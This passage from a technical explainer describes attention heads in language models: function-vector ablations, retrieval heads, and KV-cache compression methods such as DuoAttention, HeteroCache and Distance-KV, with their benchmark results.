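| No examples | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector added | 86 | 89 |
| Added, pattern heads ablated | 65 | 89 |
| Added, answer heads ablated | 13 | 29 |

Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the improvement depended on the function vector's contents. The function vector could replace the pattern heads entirely for ABB and partly for ABA, which suggests that it carries much of what they normally write. It couldn't replace the answer heads. If we know that a head contributes to a function vector, we know something about how it helps, but the model needs other kinds of head to use the information in that vector.

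### Retrieval heads and saving memory

Some of the best evidence for attention-based categories comes from long texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked models to repeat the information in it. They counted a head as copying a token from the hidden sentence if the head gave that token its largest attention weight when the model produced it. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token sentence would have a retrieval score of 0.9.

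Only about 3–6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, retrieval scores in every model fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads had a much weaker effect.

The category also predicted which tasks would suffer. In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads made the model worse at answering questions about recent news articles and at reasoning step by step, both of which require going back to earlier text. It had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. The retrieval score depends on both which token a head attends to and whether the model then produces that token. This probably helps explain why it works better than the novelty profile, which doesn't account for whether the model uses what a head attends to.

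Engineers use this distinction to save memory. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes at least 137 GB for Llama-3-8B at a million tokens. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) reduce this by keeping all keys and values for retrieval heads, but only those of the first few and most recent tokens for local heads, which they call streaming heads.

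They don't choose the heads by their attention patterns. Instead, they mix each head's normal output with its output when it can attend only to first and recent tokens:

$$o = \alpha\, o_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, o_{\text{local}}$$

Training adjusts only the $\alpha$ values. A penalty pushes them towards zero, and a second term keeps the model's final internal vectors close to their normal values as it recalls ten hidden passwords. Heads that keep a high $\alpha$ are the retrieval heads. In Mistral-7B, selecting heads this way preserved password retrieval much better than selecting them by attention. An attention pattern can't show how much the output would change if the model discarded the middle of the text.

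Performance on most long-text tasks was close to normal with full storage for 25% of heads in a Llama-2 model and 50% in a Llama-3 model. Memory use fell by factors of up to 2.55 and 1.67 respectively. The 25% and 50% are much higher than the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found, but Xiao and colleagues chose them to balance memory against accuracy, not to estimate how many retrieval heads exist. In the Llama-3 model, heads that share keys and values also have to be kept or restricted together.

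Later work questions whether a fixed list of retrieval heads is enough. *DySCO* (2026) selects heads by how much attention they give to relevant text in realistic tasks, instead of by exact copying. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the heads that are copying at each step of generating an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some point. Disabling the currently active heads did far more damage than disabling the same average number from the top of a fixed list.

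That test gives the changing list a large advantage, because Lin and colleagues first let the model produce each token, then disabled exactly the heads that had attended to the right token. They also report an overlap of 0.35 between the active heads and the fixed top 20, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. But the overlap could be at most 0.65 (13/20), even if all 13 active heads were on the fixed list. The evidence that active heads change from token to token is strong, but it doesn't make a fixed list useless.

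*HeteroCache* (2026) uses more categories. It compresses the stored tokens of "anchor" heads, whose attention stays steady, and keeps all the tokens of "volatile" heads, whose attention shifts quickly. Within each cluster of similar heads, it keeps all the tokens of one "pivot" head and compresses those of the rest, the "satellites". When the pivot's attention shifts, HeteroCache updates the satellites' stored tokens. These categories are for managing memory and don't measure what the heads contribute to an answer.

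Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Distance-KV* that a head can retrieve well at some distances and poorly at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, head 22 in layer 2 retrieved better from nearby text, while head 8 in layer 21 retrieved better from distant text. Their method divides the text into stretches of 128 tokens and learns which stretches to keep for each head. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, it reduced memory for stored keys and values by 65% and made generation 1.66 times as fast.

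They also compared simpler rules that used the same amount of memory. These are the average scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, at 128,000 tokens:

| Rule for what to keep | Score |
|---|---|
| Same distances for all heads in a layer | 12.7 |
| All or nothing for each head | 44.5 |
| Different distances for each head, shuffled | 54.7 |
| Different distances for each head, as learned | 63.7 |

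Whole-head labels score 19.2 points lower than the full method. Letting each head keep shuffled stretches recovers 10.2 of those points, so about half of the gap does not come from finding the right distances. Head identity still matters a great deal, because a rule based on distance alone does far worse than one based on heads alone.

On LongBench, a set of more varied long-document tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.5 without compression, 47.3 with Distance-KV and 46.9 with DuoAttention. DuoAttention's division of heads into retrieval and local ones therefore preserves nearly all of the model's performance on these tasks. Distance-KV's finer division helps most with very long texts. At 128,000 tokens on RULER, Distance-KV beat the best competing compression method by 5.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 9.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B.
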